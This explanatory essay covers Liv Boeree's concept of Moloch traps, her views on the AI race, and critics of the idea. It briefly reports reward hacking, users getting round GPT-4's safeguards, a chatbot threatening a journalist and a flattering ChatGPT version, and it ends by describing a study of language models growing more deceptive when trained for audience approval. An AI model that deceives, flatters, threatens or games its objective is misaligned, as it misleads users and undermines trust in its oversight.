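# Liv Boeree on Moloch traps, win-win competition and the AI race

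## What a Moloch trap is and how Boeree took up the idea

Liv Boeree is a British former poker champion who trained in astrophysics and now works as a science communicator and podcast host. She argues that many of the world's largest problems, including climate change and the race to build powerful AI, come from competitions whose incentives push each player toward choices that leave everyone worse off. She calls such a competition a Moloch trap, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

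In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), a podcast conversation with the host Spencer Greenberg, Boeree said that after twelve years of poker she couldn't stop asking whether the game she was looking at was zero-sum, positive-sum or negative-sum. A game is zero-sum when the players' gains and losses add up to zero. If five people each bring $100 to a card table, they leave with $500 between them (ignoring any fee to the house), so whatever some have won, the others have lost. A game is positive-sum when the total grows, as when two people trade and each prefers what they receive to what they gave up, and negative-sum when the total shrinks.

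She also said that no real game is strictly zero-sum, because there are always externalities, meaning harms or benefits to people outside the contest. At the poker table money only changes hands, but the game also affects lives away from it, and for some people learning to play was the worst thing that could have happened. Boeree goes back and forth on whether the world is better off with poker, and thinks it probably is. Her happier example is the Olympics, where athletes compete for a fixed number of medals but people in every country enjoy watching.

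According to Boeree, the simplest Moloch trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms and press each to inform on the other. In a common version, each serves one year if both keep quiet and two years if both inform. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves three years. Informing therefore shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, from one year to none if the other keeps quiet and from three years to two if the other informs. So both inform, and each serves two years when they could have served one.

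Greenberg called this an odd example, since the rest of us may want the prisoners in jail. The objection matters because "worse for all" in these games means worse for all the players, and outsiders may be happy with the result.

### The beauty-filter game

Most of the traps Boeree talks about have many players. Her own first example was the beauty filter, which improves a face at the touch of a button in apps such as Instagram. In *Liv Boeree*, an August 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said she had been trying to grow her Instagram following when she noticed how good the filters made her look, and that everyone else seemed to be using them. She told Greenberg that after filtering a photo she had really liked, she would no longer like the original. But more attractive pictures get more likes, and likes bring followers, so anyone trying to become an influencer has a reason to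 use the filter.

Boeree doesn't put numbers on this. Some invented ones show how the pressure works. Ten influencers share 100 units of attention in proportion to the weight of their photos. An unfiltered photo has weight 1 and a filtered photo has weight 2. Using the filter costs its user 3 units, which stands for the damage to her self-image. Here is what one influencer gets, depending on how many of the other nine filter:

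| Others who filter | She doesn't filter | She filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

If nobody filters, each person gets 10 units of attention. A lone filterer holds 2 of the 11 units of weight, so she gets 18.2 units of attention, or 15.2 after the 3-unit deduction for filtering. The right-hand column is higher in every row, including the rows left out. If *k* of the others filter, she gets 100/(10 + *k*) without the filter and 200/(11 + *k*) − 3 with it. The extra attention from filtering shrinks from 8.2 units when nobody else filters to 4.7 when everyone else does, but it always exceeds the 3-unit deduction, so she does better by filtering whatever the others do.

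All ten therefore filter, and each ends up with 7. Each still gets 10 units of attention, as at the start, but together they have lost 30 units by filtering. The contest for attention was zero-sum, and the filters made the whole game negative-sum. Nobody can fix this alone, because anyone who stops filtering while the others continue drops to 5.3. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium: no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In *Moloch*, an AI Alignment Forum entry, Ruby and Ravid define the phenomenon as a bad Nash equilibrium.

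The result depends on the made-up numbers. If using the filter meant losing 9 units, nobody would use it. At a loss of 6, five of the ten would filter and five wouldn't, and all of them would still have less than the original 10 units. All ten filter only when the loss is small enough for each person to accept. The game also leaves out the followers, whose self-image may suffer as well. That harm is an externality and would make the total worse.

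### What counts as a trap

A Moloch trap, also called a multipolar trap, is a competition in which each player's incentives lead to an outcome that is worse for all. Boeree uses the term broadly to cover arms races, coordination problems and the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking a little more. For example, if everyone along a river finds it cheaper to pollute than to install a filtration system, they ruin the river they all drink from.

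Boeree limits the term to competition in which the reward to the individual conflicts with the good of the whole. A killer who enjoys hurting people isn't a Moloch problem, because he wasn't responding to the rules of a game. She told Fridman that an asteroid isn't one either, since no one is competing. Plenty of competition is healthy, such as the rivalry between teams at the physics laboratory CERN to be first to find the Higgs boson. She admits that someone has to define the good of the whole, which takes moral philosophy, and she mostly trusts people's intuitions about it.

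A trap is more likely when prizes are large and penalties small, when there are many players and no governing body, and when players have poor information about what the others are doing. Doping in sport shows why information matters. Boeree imagined a runner who thinks each of her 30 opponents has only a 5% chance of cheating. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An honest runner can conclude that the race is already unfair and start to talk herself into cheating, even if all her opponents are clean.

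When Greenberg asked whether Moloch was behind many of the world's biggest problems, Boeree said it was arguably *the* source of them. Cattle farmers on the edge of the Amazon don't want the whole forest gone, she said, but each expects the neighbor to clear the land anyway. Countries burn the cheapest fuel to avoid falling behind. News outlets write inflammatory headlines because their rivals do. Critics doubt that one concept can explain so much.

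### From child sacrifice to game theory

The name comes from the Bible, where Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Boeree tells the legend as the story of a war-obsessed cult that gave up what it loved most in return for military power, though she says nobody knows whether the cult existed. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), a man goes beneath a gleaming city, finds a machine that keeps the city running but kills its workers, and has a vision of the machine as Moloch. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, Allen Ginsberg got the idea for his 1955 poem "Howl" from the film. In the poem, Moloch has a mind of "pure machinery" and seems to be an entire civilization.

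In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) read Ginsberg's poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. He worked through fourteen cases to show that the answer could be "nobody". Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism, which Alexander thought was a big part of it but not quite a fit.

One of Alexander's examples is about rats on an island. At first food is plentiful and the rats make art, but they breed until food runs short. Then a sect of rats gives up art to spend more time scrounging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to bring it back goes extinct. Alexander put sweatshop owners in the same position, since an owner might like to pay workers more but would be driven out of business by a cheaper rival. In all these cases, people compete for a prize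 and get a chance to improve their odds by sacrificing something else of value. Those who take the chance replace those who don't. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. Nobody inside the system can fix this, though someone with what Alexander called a god's-eye view easily could.

Alexander gave four reasons why things haven't sunk all the way to the bottom. Sometimes there are resources to spare. There are physical limits, since starving workers produce little. Companies and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want. And people coordinate by making and enforcing agreements. He expected technology to erode the first three and to advance faster than people's ability to coordinate. The way out he proposed was a superintelligent machine that shares human values and can suppress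 all competition, like a gardener in charge of the entire universe.

Boeree told Fridman that the essay might be her favorite piece of writing ever, and she kept its core ideas of sacrifice, a race to the bottom and a view from above that no player has. She simplified the rest, replacing Alexander's fourteen cases and theory of the far future with the example of a football stadium. Someone at the front stands up to see better, everyone behind has to stand too, and soon the whole crowd is standing with the same view as before. She also leaves out the gardener. She told Greenberg that the most robust kind of coordination would be partly centralized and partly not.

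Boeree's main addition was to make Moloch a villain. Alexander used the demon's name to make nearly the opposite point, that picturing the system as a person shows how little it resembles one. Boeree thinks it helps "to have a bad guy with a name and a face", and in her videos she dresses up as Moloch, a character in red and black who must win whatever game is in front of him. She later invented a second figure, Win-Win, as his superior. Greenberg agreed with her that people rally more readily against an enemy than against an abstraction. That's plausible, though neither of them offered evidence for it, and a villain may also encourage people to look for culprits in a situation that can arise without any.

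Boeree also extended the idea to psychology. She said a trap often starts because a few people are self-interested enough to do the bad thing first. She recognizes the attitude from her youth, when she was "pathologically" competitive and miserable whenever she lost. Alexander's rat example doesn't depend on any particular attitude, as the foraging sect takes over because fewer of its members die, whatever they feel about art.

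The disagreement affects whether persuasion can do any good. Greenberg suggested that even a group of altruists could do great harm inside a bad enough system. Boeree accepted this for some cases. She agreed that a Cold War government with ten nuclear weapons, facing a rival with a hundred, had no real choice. But she thought users of beauty filters have more freedom, and offered as proof that she gained followers when she took a public stand against the filters.

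That can't happen in the ten-player game above, where a refuser always loses attention, so payoffs in real life are less rigid than in the model. But Boeree already had an audience and had turned her refusal into something worth watching. An unknown influencer who quietly stops using the filter shouldn't expect the same reward.

### The videos and the podcast

Boeree turned the filter argument into her first video on the subject, *Moloch: The Beauty Wars*. It came out in about the autumn of 2021, since she said in August 2022 that it was nearly a year old. At the time of the Fridman interview she was working on another, *The Attention Wars*, which she apparently released as *Moloch: The Media Wars*. She told Fridman that news outlets and social media platforms depend on engagement, and that anger gets people to comment and share more than fear or disgust does. Outlets that need the money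 therefore publish what makes people angry, she argued, and the public ends up divided even over harmless topics.

By the spring of 2023 she was applying the idea more widely. Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), a podcast interview from March 16, also covered scientific citations. Two weeks later, in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, Boeree (2023) spoke for an hour and a half with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which tries to improve public discussion of catastrophic risks. She had already borrowed a phrase from him, calling Moloch the "generator function" of existential risks, though not of all of them. They discussed whether bad people or a bad system is to blame, and how competition drives AI development. She released the conversation as part of the Moloch series, before she had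 her own podcast.

The podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, was new in November 2023. Boeree describes it as a search for solutions to humanity's biggest problems through game theory, under the slogan "Don't hate the players, change the game!" Her guests include people who don't share her outlook. In September 2025 she interviewed Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, who thinks that trying to control AI with fixed values will fail. That November the British politician Katie Lam discussed Britain's stagnating economy. In January 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen told Boeree that fears of mass unemployment and collapse from AI are often overstated, and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed what might come after superintelligence.

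In February 2026, Boeree released an episode about how AI language models play poker. It was her channel's first paid partnership, made with Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle. She told her audience that the views were her own but that she had a direct financial incentive.

On April 1, 2026, Boeree hosted an "anti-debate" on whether governments or markets should control AI. The guests were Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher turned whistleblower. They began with opening statements and rebuttals, as in an ordinary debate. They then did a round of steelmanning (putting an opponent's case in its strongest form) and a round of looking for weak points. They spent the longest part, about 26 of the 86 minutes, working out a position both could accept.

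## Boeree's case for win-win competition and for changing the AI race

Boeree told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that competition is by and large a positive force and drives much of human progress. She considers a contest healthy if what earns a player the reward is also good for the whole. One way to apply this test is to imagine every player getting better at whatever wins. When carmakers compete on safety, drivers benefit whichever company wins. In her October 2023 TED talk, she gave safer cars and more efficient solar panels as examples of healthy competition, according to Video Highlight's *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*.

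The Olympics pass Boeree's test as long as training is the best way to win, but start to fail it when doping becomes the best way, even if the medals and the audience stay the same. Greenberg pointed out that this can depend on how good the drug testing is. If officials catch nearly everyone who dopes and the penalties are severe, doping stops being worth it. The same would be true if the drugs were very expensive or dangerous. Boeree agreed, so her test is about incentives, and the same sport can pass or fail depending on its rules.

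Social media platforms earn money from advertising, so they compete for users' time, and this competition isn't win-win. Boeree said that if asked during an Instagram session, she would probably say she was enjoying herself, but afterwards she regrets spending two hours on cat videos. She would rather platforms competed on how well they teach people about complicated topics and how happily their users get along.

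Greenberg asked whether a site like that would lose to the ones that maximize the time users spend. Boeree said this was part of the problem, and that the whole media business might need new rules because the platforms also compete with newspapers and television. Greenberg then suggested a smaller step: a platform could ask perhaps one user in a thousand how good they felt about the last few minutes, and try to improve the answers. Boeree first thought that rivals who didn't do this would win, but she hoped that people now know enough about their own habits to reward a company that tried. This expects a lot of users who, like her, keep swiping through videos they later regret.

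Boeree traces the problem to companies competing on profit alone, which leaves out harms to people's minds and to the environment. She thinks capitalism has created more prosperity than any other system and wants to keep it, but with those harms counted in what companies compete on.

Boeree prefers to call competition "healthy" or "unhealthy" rather than use terms like "positive-sum". In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2023, she said that she likes to count externalities and call a friendly game of chess positive-sum. That annoys game theorists, who count only the payoffs inside the game. The host, Fin Moorhouse, gave her another reason to avoid the term. A positive-sum game can still be a trap, because in some games the players could all gain by working together, but the only stable outcome is that somebody defects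 early.

### Win-Win and the infinite game

After dressing up as Moloch for her videos, Boeree wondered what the god of healthy competition would be like. She called the character Win-Win because she couldn't think of a better name. She discussed both figures on the Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2023, after talking about how to resist Moloch and build new institutions.

Boeree describes Win-Win as a playful, mischievous character who is fond of games and knows when to compete and when to cooperate. She doesn't want Win-Win seen as Moloch's opposite, because that would put the two on the same scale. In her account, Win-Win is more powerful and can let Moloch exist until he overreaches. When Greenberg said the description reminded him of the Burning Man festival, she said that was Win-Win going to a party.

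She connects the two characters to *Finite and Infinite Games*, a book by James Carse. People play a finite game to win, and it ends when someone does. The only aim of an infinite game is to keep playing. For example, a company that ruins a fishery to have its best year ever wins a finite game but ends an infinite one. Boeree told Greenberg that if enough people adopted the infinite outlook, we might "emerge our way out" of the problem, though she didn't want to rest all our hopes on that.

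She tried a more ambitious definition with Moorhouse, in which Moloch permanently curtails complexity and Win-Win allows more of it. She used "complexity" to mean the richness and variety that make the Earth so hard to describe or simulate. A misaligned AI that filled the universe with paper clips, as in a well-known thought experiment, would leave it very boring. Moorhouse replied that white noise is also extremely hard to describe, and nobody wants a universe of that. Boeree said the complexity she valued was a dance between pattern and randomness. That rules out both the paper clips and the noise, but it doesn't provide a way to measure which of two futures is better.

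Boeree told Greenberg that she lacks the knowledge to produce a mathematically rigorous solution. She said she can instead "paint a vibe" of the attitude she thinks people need, and she called the result "my hand-wavy solution to the Moloch problem".

### Two ways out of a trap

Boeree sees two ways to solve a Moloch trap. One is to change the rules so that the incentives no longer produce the bad outcome. The other is to change the players' outlook so that they see where everyone's choices lead and accept a short-term loss. She told Greenberg that both seemed "equally impossible" for something as large as clickbait.

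The invented beauty-filter game from earlier shows how these differ. In that game, all ten influencers filter because the extra attention outweighs a 3-unit loss. Suppose the platform adds a 6-unit fine for filtering. The filter is no longer worth using, so everyone stops and goes back from 7 units to 10, and nobody pays the fine. A change of outlook has the same effect if all ten come to care about their followers' self-image as much as they would about losing 6 units.

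But people rarely all change their minds together. Here is what happens if only some of the ten give up the filter on principle:

| Number who quit | Each quitter gets | Each remaining filterer gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 7.0 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | – |

When five quit, the other five get 10.3 units each, which is more than they would have if nobody filtered. Persuading half the players therefore makes the rest harder to persuade. But if six quit together, each of them gets slightly more than the 7 units they had when everyone was filtering, so a majority could leave the trap without losing anything. They would still have to trust one another, because any one of the six could go back to the filter and get 10.3.

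Boeree concluded that many traps need both remedies. People have to understand the trap and feel some responsibility for it, and they need a way to coordinate, with rules that reward the selfless and punish the selfish. Greenberg mentioned Kickstarter, where backers pay for a project only if enough others do. A pledge to stop using filters could work the same way, taking effect once six people had signed.

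That wouldn't stop someone from signing and then cheating, so Boeree also wants better information and worse consequences for defecting. She was excited by zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg had heard of a proposal to use related methods in nuclear disarmament, so that inspectors could confirm an object is a warhead without learning how it works. Boeree isn't an expert on these methods, and she wasn't sure that more information always helps. She said that nuclear deterrence partly depends on not knowing exactly what the other side has, and that cheap surveillance might make the standoff more or less volatile.

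Boeree cites treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can change the rules. Her examples of change that starts with ordinary people are the moral turn against slavery, which meant giving up an economic advantage, and concern for animals, which she said grew before the laws did. Greenberg noted that ending slavery in the United States took force. Boeree also thinks humans are naturally cooperative, and that gossip evolved partly because a tribe needs to know who is behaving badly. She told Greenberg that the bottom-up approach was probably one of the most promising. But in the Hear This Idea interview, she said these defenses were good enough only before modern technology, because one ruthless person with enough technological power could now ruin the game for everyone.

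### Why a careful company would rush

In May 2023 Boeree discussed the race to AGI with Tristan Harris, founder of the Center for Humane Technology, at a conference. Summit's *Tristan Harris and Liv Boeree Talk Game Theory* groups the race with climate change, political polarization and nuclear proliferation as a product of misaligned incentives. She set out her argument most fully in the TED talk that October and in a January 2024 interview with the cardiologist Eric Topol for his podcast Ground Truths.

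The AI race offers an enormous prize. In her TED talk, Boeree compared AI, and AGI especially, to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. She told Greenberg that Google DeepMind was once alone in the race, before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined. The companies compete for computing power, funding and talented staff, and most must satisfy investors who want results soon, whatever the company's stated mission.

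A chief executive may believe her team could build powerful AI safely with enough time, but not know whether her rivals would be as careful. If she slows down, a less careful company may release its system first, and the world faces the danger anyway. Speeding up can therefore seem responsible, but Boeree expects the time saved to come from "the slow boring stuff like safety checks". The other chief executives can reason about her in the same way, so Boeree thinks leaders would be stuck in the trap "even if they were perfectly enlightened".

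This doesn't yet show that the race is bad. Boeree told Topol that if it were "trivially easy" to align powerful AI, meaning to make it do what is good for humanity, and to minimize accidents, we would want more competition because it would get us there faster. She doesn't think it is that easy. An AI may learn to score well on its training objective without doing what its makers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Criminals may also get hold of a system that works perfectly. She said "the last thing you want is more speed" if things are heading in the wrong direction.

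So someone who thinks alignment is easy could agree that the companies are under this pressure and still be glad of it. Alignment could also be anywhere between trivially easy and impossible, and Boeree doesn't say how hard it would have to be before the harm from extra competition outweighed the benefit of getting useful AI sooner.

Boeree also worries about AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. She told Moorhouse that AI will help any industry do more of what it already does. It could make alcohol companies better at marketing, or meth dealers better at selling meth. In these cases, the owner's profits conflict with the good of everyone else.

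Moorhouse asked why companies haven't already ruined the world, if chasing profit is so dangerous. Boeree said she felt conflicted. She enjoys what companies make, but she wondered how much worse things would be without regulation and legal liability. She also thinks the economy is borrowing from the future by using up oil and rare materials. Moorhouse suggested that companies are also slow and get less efficient as they grow. Boeree agreed, but thought a growing group of AI agents might not have that limit.

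### What she asks of AI leaders

Competitive pressure explains why decent people might rush, but Boeree also worries that some leaders enjoy the race too much. In the TED talk she quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, without naming him. He had said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance." She told Ground Truths that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning poker and needed an almost psychopathic willingness to go for her opponents' throats. That attitude can be useful in a game that has clear boundaries, involves only people who chose to play, and does little harm to outsiders. The race to AGI doesn't meet those conditions, since most of the people it could hurt never agreed to take part.

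Boeree made a similar point against Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, prominent AI researchers who, according to Topol, expect humans to remain in charge as AI improves. She said she deeply hoped they were right, but she thinks the precautionary principle applies when people's lives are at stake and they have no say, even if the probability of disaster is very small. On this view, critics don't have to prove that disaster is coming, because it is up to developers to provide nearly airtight proof that their systems will do what the developers intend.

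Boeree cited GPT-4 as evidence, saying that OpenAI tested it for six months before releasing it and that users then found ways around its safeguards within days. She granted that GPT-4 was no explicit threat to humanity. The example supports her claim that controlling these systems isn't trivial, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Demanding near-certainty could also block almost any powerful technology, which would be a serious loss if AI is as useful as she believes. She told Topol that she also feared the opposite mistake, in which governments become tyrannical while trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of the wrong hands.

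In the TED talk, Boeree said that smart regulation might help but that the players inside the game have the most influence. She wants AI leaders to put the greater good ahead of their own success, which is the reverse of what usually happens. She said that some leading labs had taken steps in this direction but that far more was needed. When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who works on AI alignment praised almost all of it but doubted that willing leaders would be free to act.

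Her second suggestion, which requires less self-sacrifice, was that companies could compete over who has the best security criteria and who is most dedicated to alignment research. That would be a race to the top, and it would pass her test for healthy competition because the public would gain whichever company won. For it to work, somebody has to reward the winner. If talented engineers insisted on working at the safest lab, or large customers insisted on buying from it, a chief executive could get ahead by taking more care.

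### From the TED talk to the anti-debate

By November 2025 Boeree was putting more weight on governments and institutions. *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the AI podcast series The Last Invention, presented her and the philosopher Will MacAskill as "AI scouts", people who think the world can and perhaps should build superintelligence but has to prepare for it. She said humanity was on a "lose-lose path" and that the way to a good future was narrow. Giving up on AI would also have a downside for her, because she said we need more intelligence to solve collective problems such as climate change, where people have understood the cause for decades but still can't agree to act.

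She still thought companies were releasing products too early. Her examples included a Microsoft chatbot that threatened a journalist and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. She said some lab leaders she knows would like to test for longer but fear losing engineers who want to work on the latest and best products. She thinks the public should put pressure on the people with the most power while having some sympathy for their position.

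The AI race between the United States and China terrified Boeree. If there were no other option, she would rather the United States won, because she values personal freedom, but she doubted that anyone could win under current conditions. She advised exhausting diplomacy first, and thought people in both countries should see the incentive trap as their common enemy, rather than each other. In the same year, she recorded a live episode with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two groups concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

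Asked on The Last Invention whether she had something in common with accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, Boeree called herself a "wisdom accelerator". She argued that new technology currently shapes society's institutions, which then shape what people believe. She wants to reverse this order. People would first decide what kind of future they want to leave their grandchildren, then build institutions on principles that fit that future, and the institutions would guide the technology. She didn't explain how to do this while AI companies are racing, and institutions usually take much longer to build than AI models.

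The anti-debate between Ball and Kokotajlo is a small attempt at such an institution. In an ordinary debate, the speakers gain by winning over the audience, whether or not anybody ends up closer to the truth, so it's doubtful that such a debate would pass Boeree's own test. In *Anti-Debate*, Boeree (2026) still gave the two men an either-or question, but she had them look for weak points in their own arguments and encouraged them to find solutions that neither had started with.

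Boeree was already interested in better ways of arguing in 2023, when she praised the Society Library, a project that maps all the arguments on a disputed topic. She said eight analysts had taken about eight months to cover the debate over the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. An anti-debate is far quicker, but it depends on two guests who are willing to try it. Boeree calls the format experimental and asked viewers how to improve it and which of the two men they had found more compelling.

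## Critics of Moloch as an explanation

Boeree's boldest claim is that misaligned competition is arguably the source of the world's biggest problems. Few people have challenged her on it directly. Most critics write about Alexander's essay or other people who use the word "Moloch", so their objections apply to Boeree only where she makes the same argument.

Her Clearer Thinking interview shows how broadly the idea can be applied. Greenberg asked whether a one-party system would be free of Moloch. Boeree said she preferred to keep the term for competitive systems, but added that some people see dictatorship as the end point of a Molochian process, in which the most ruthless competitor has won. He also asked about harmful ideologies, such as a religious belief that tells its followers to kill civilians. She said this could be Molochian too, because ideas compete to spread, but she found it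 hard to be certain. If Moloch can explain fierce competition, the absence of competition and murderous beliefs, it's hard to think of a disaster that would count as evidence against the explanation.

### Blaming a different god

Some critics of Alexander's essay make this point with a second Canaanite god, Mot, who brought famine and drought. If Mot stands for everything people suffer because they lack technology, he is to blame whenever someone dies of a disease that nobody can cure yet. There are even maddening near misses, like the ones that make Moloch so vivid. For example, the Romans had toy steam engines but never turned them into an industrial revolution.

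Most people would find this a strange way to explain disease. Not having a cure is normal, even when nothing is holding one back, and people have to work hard to change that. When something does block a cure, such as a bad regulation, it's clearer to blame the regulation.

The critics make the same argument about coordination. Large groups of strangers don't cooperate by default. Cooperation at that scale takes inventions such as the limited liability company, which people had to think up and improve just as they did the steam engine. It also takes protection against abuse, because dictators have often come to power by praising unity. The critics therefore consider "we could just agree" no more of a plan than "we could just invent it", and think Moloch explains the world's problems about as well as Mot does. They are happy to keep Moloch as a rallying cry, but they don't accept it as a cause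 of those problems.

The best reply is that Moloch and Mot require different solutions. Pollution along a river would stop if everyone living there made an agreement they couldn't break, but even if everyone in the world sincerely agreed that a disease should be cured, people would still die of it until somebody found the cure. In a trap, the players already have what they need except a way to rely on one another. Coordination also affects which technologies people build, so some of the harm blamed on Mot may really be due to Moloch.

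This reply defends the concept but not Boeree's larger claim. It can show that a particular group would stop if its members could trust each other, but not that most of the world's suffering has this kind of cause. A lot of suffering comes from disease and poverty that people would escape sooner with better medicine and tools.

### When cooperation survives

Other critics think Alexander made defection look too strong. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply to the essay, argues that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish, while Alexander seems to assume they are 100% selfish.

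Whether 5% is enough depends on how many people get hurt. On Hear This Idea, Boeree described fish farmers who share a lake and can each install an expensive filter to keep it clean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten farms, a filter costs $30,000 a year, and each farm without one costs every farm, including itself, $10,000. A farmer who switches off her filter gains $20,000 and costs the other nine a total of $90,000. If she values a dollar of their losses at five cents of her own, she counts that as $4,500 and still switches it off. With 100 farms, the others would lose $990,000, which she would count as $49,500, so she would leave the filter on. A little concern for others can therefore be enough when the harm reaches many people, provided that concern extends to strangers.

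Cooperation can also survive among selfish players. Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when people copy whatever earns the most. Jonah Wilberg has applied it to Alexander's essay. In a reply to *Unpacking Jonah Wilberg's Goddess of Everything Else*, he agreed that cooperation can grow when players meet repeatedly or mostly deal with players like themselves.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for example, keeping quiet adds one year to a suspect's own sentence and takes two years off the other's. If half of a population always keeps quiet, the other half always informs, and they meet at random, the quiet ones serve two years on average and the informers serve one, so informing spreads. If people instead meet their own type 80% of the time, the quiet ones serve 1.4 years on average and the informers 1.6, so keeping quiet spreads. The general condition for cooperation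 to spread is Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the other player, *c* is the cost to oneself, and *r* is how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator. In this example *r* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is above the required 0.5.

Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the two suspects expect to be arrested together again with probability *w* after each arrest. Each could play tit-for-tat, which means keeping quiet the first time and then copying the other's previous choice. Two such players each serve one year per arrest. Someone who always informs against a tit-for-tat player goes free the first time and then serves two years for each later arrest. When *w* is 0.8 there are five arrests on average, so the informer expects to serve eight years in total, while a tit-for-tat player facing another expects to serve five. Against a tit-for-tat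 player, tit-for-tat does better than constant informing whenever *w* is above one half.

Wilberg also mentioned spatial structure. People who deal only with their neighbors can form clusters of cooperators, where those in the middle rarely meet a defector. In one standard model, cooperation spreads if the benefit of a cooperative act is more than *k* times its cost, where *k* is the number of neighbors each person has. Cooperation therefore has the best chance in small, close-knit groups.

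The evolutionary objection is a good answer to the bleakest reading of Alexander, in which whoever sacrifices the most always takes over. But it depends on the benefits of cooperation going mostly to other cooperators, which is impossible for a global problem. A country that keeps burning coal gets the same cooler climate as the countries that stopped. Likewise, refraining from building an AI that could kill everyone also protects those who don't refrain. Clusters and reputation may still help a little in games with many players, but mostly someone has to change the payoffs with rewards, penalties or a bargain over something else the players want. The objection is therefore stronger for local traps like the fish farms than for the global ones that worry Boeree most.

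### Capitalism by another name

The sociologist Mark Carrigan thinks the word "Moloch" lets people who fear AGI avoid discussing capitalism. In a short blog post, he criticizes the physicist Max Tegmark, not Boeree, for saying in an interview that Moloch was tricking people into a race to build AGI. Carrigan found it odd that such a committed rationalist should use folklore to explain competition between companies when political economy and even mainstream economics were available. He said Tegmark sometimes used Moloch as a synonym for capitalist competition, but at other times seemed to treat it as a real force, which explained away the destructive motives of the people involved.

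Boeree does criticize capitalism by name. She told Greenberg that its focus on a single metric was a "fatal flaw", and her remedy of making companies count the harm they do is standard economics. She also devoted a podcast episode with Jim Rutt, an early internet entrepreneur, to whether capitalism, historically a great blessing, is turning into a curse. In *Me on Liv Beoree's WinWin Podcast*, Rutt called the present system "Game A" and said it was fundamentally self-terminating. Boeree has been more cautious about the proposed replacement, Game B, in which people would mainly cooperate but could still compete. She told Greenberg that it sounded very cool in principle and that she was no expert.

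She also has a good reason not to replace "Moloch" with "capitalism", since the Soviet Union wasn't capitalist and still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. But Carrigan's complaint about motives applies to her too. A company that harms people may be trapped by its rivals, or its owners may simply be getting rich. Calling both cases Moloch makes it harder to tell them apart, and the difference matters because owners who like the current arrangement will fight any attempt to change it.

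### Too gloomy about markets

The opposite complaint is that markets and institutions already work far better than talk of Moloch suggests. If companies had to make every sacrifice that gave them an edge, restaurants would serve the cheapest food that didn't immediately kill their customers. Where Alexander saw Moloch in Las Vegas, someone else could see thousands of strangers turning up to work and doing their jobs properly, in a country that bans casinos in most places but makes exceptions for a few cities. Boeree has some sympathy for this kind of variety. She told Hear This Idea that an advertisement made of drones in the night sky struck her as the start of a race to the bottom, but that she would also like the world to have one city covered in billboards, with a firm fence around it.

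Competition between companies may also be too weak to produce Alexander's results. The rats in his example give up art because the sects that keep it die out. In a comment that Hear This Idea published alongside Boeree's interview, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that well-run companies don't take over the economy the way a fitter virus variant displaces the others. Companies can't copy themselves reliably, so good and bad ones exist side by side for decades. The same page quotes a report on two researchers who studied data on more than 23,000 public companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies grow.

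The economist Tyler Cowen, who told Boeree in January 2026 that people often overstate the dangers of AI, expects similar friction to slow AI down. In a separate interview, Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he predicted that AI would raise annual US growth by about half a percentage point, from roughly 2% to 2.5%, because human bottlenecks hold back any process. Cowen was talking about growth, not Moloch, but if institutions are slow to adopt a new technology, their rivals are under less pressure to follow.

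Boeree agrees with much of this. When Greenberg said humanity's record on these problems wasn't great, she replied, "Well, we're still here." She pointed out that the world had cut its live nuclear weapons from about 60,000 to around 13,000 over the previous thirty years, and that countries have kept Antarctica for peaceful science since 1959. But in her examples governments negotiated treaties and kept to them, which is evidence that institutions can overcome a trap, not that markets alone would have.

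### An experiment with language models

Nearly all of this is argument from examples. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested part of the mechanism experimentally, asking whether training a language model to win over an audience also makes it more deceptive.

The experiments tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. For every training item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on both and picked a favorite. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called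 text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared the finished texts with the original material and flagged problems.

Here are the main results for text feedback:

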